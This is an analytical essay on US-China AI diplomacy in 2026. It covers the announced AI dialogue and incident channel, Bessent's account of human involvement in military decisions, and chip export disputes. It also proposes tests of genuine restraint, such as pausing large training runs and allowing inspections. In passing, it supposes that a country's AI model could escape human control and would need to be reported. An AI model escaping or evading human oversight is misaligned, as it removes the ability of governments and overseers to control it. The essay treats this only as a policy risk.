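The American name for the US-China dialogue on AI, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue". Neither mentions a limit on building superintelligence, and *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected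 recent calls from the American technology industry to slow development.

China and the US agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not restrict the system itself. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough to use the new channel for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

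Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The day after the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He told CNBC that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

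The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on safety and says AI must always remain under human control. The article does not mention a military agreement. Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration that day, but none of its four points, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), is about AI. According to Udinmwen, neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

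| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Both countries' presidents affirmed it in 2024 |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments announced it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it, without defining an incident |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent announced it; China's account has only a general call for human control |
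| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent said he expected it |
| Limits on training or capability | Neither government has announced any |

The channel and the dialogue are agreements only to talk, but they could make later limits easier. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Washington and Moscow set up a similarly modest nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later. AI in 2026 is developing so fast that a nine-year wait would probably be far too long.

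### China's stated position

China's leaders speak about the dangers of AI more often than Trump does. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

If China's leaders believe that AI could escape human control, their *D* is high and a treaty would need less inspection than American officials assume. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days of unofficial meetings about this risk in Shanghai and Beijing before the Beijing summit. The American visitors found some interest in the subject and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. But they had gone to China to argue for such talks, and people who attend AI safety conferences may worry more about the risk than the officials who fund AI.

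China also has reasons to talk about danger without intending to stop. A country that is behind benefits if the one ahead slows down. Xi's call for human control does not commit his government to any limit, and China still wants to develop AI quickly and to have access to advanced chips. After the Beijing summit, its foreign ministry said that the two countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI.

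The chip dispute gives a better idea of what each side will accept. By May the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to around ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each, but few orders followed. According to an analysis from Fudan University, China objected to the conditions, which included testing in the United States and a payment to the US government, and feared that someone might tamper with the chips. These objections suggest that China would resist an AI treaty that relies on monitoring devices inside American chips.

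Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. The consultant George Chen expects the US and China to make progress on farm trade first because AI and chips are more contentious (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### What real restraint would look like

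Restraint is convincing when a government gives up something it wants and could otherwise have. American chip controls do not show this kind of restraint, because they restrict China. China's small orders of American chips do not show it either, because Bessent and Chinese analysts agree that China is trying to build its own.

The clearest evidence that a government would hold back would be its decision to stop a training run it could have allowed. For example, the United States and China might each name their largest data centres and forbid any run above 10^26 operations there for six months. Satellites can find sites large enough for such a run, and inspectors could confirm that some of the equipment was switched off. A government could still use a hidden site, but leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle would be expensive enough to show that it took the limit seriously.

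A country's support for a halt would be more convincing if that country were ahead in AI, since one that was behind might welcome a pause for selfish reasons. China's calls for caution would become much more credible if its companies took the lead and it still supported a limit.

Letting the other side's experts into even one working data centre would also be good evidence, because it would expose commercial and perhaps military secrets. Punishing a national champion would be good evidence too. If China fined or closed one of its leading AI companies for exceeding a safety limit, just as it imprisoned He Jiankui, other governments would have some reason to believe it would enforce a treaty at home. The same applies to an American penalty large enough to hurt OpenAI or Google.

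The incident channel provides an easier test. A government that reported an escape by one of its own country's models within a day or two, before the other side discovered it, would show that it was willing to admit a weakness to reduce a shared danger. Using the channel only to complain about the other country's models would not show this. The two sides could begin by agreeing on whether an event like the July attack on Hugging Face has to be reported, and how soon.

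The military understanding would be much harder to test. Each government could publish a list of the decisions that need human approval and show the procedure in exercises, but outsiders could not tell whether an officer in a real crisis was judging the AI system's advice or just approving it. Publishing the rules would still give the understanding a firmer basis than one official's description of a private conversation. Trump and Xi could publish them as early as mid-December, when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
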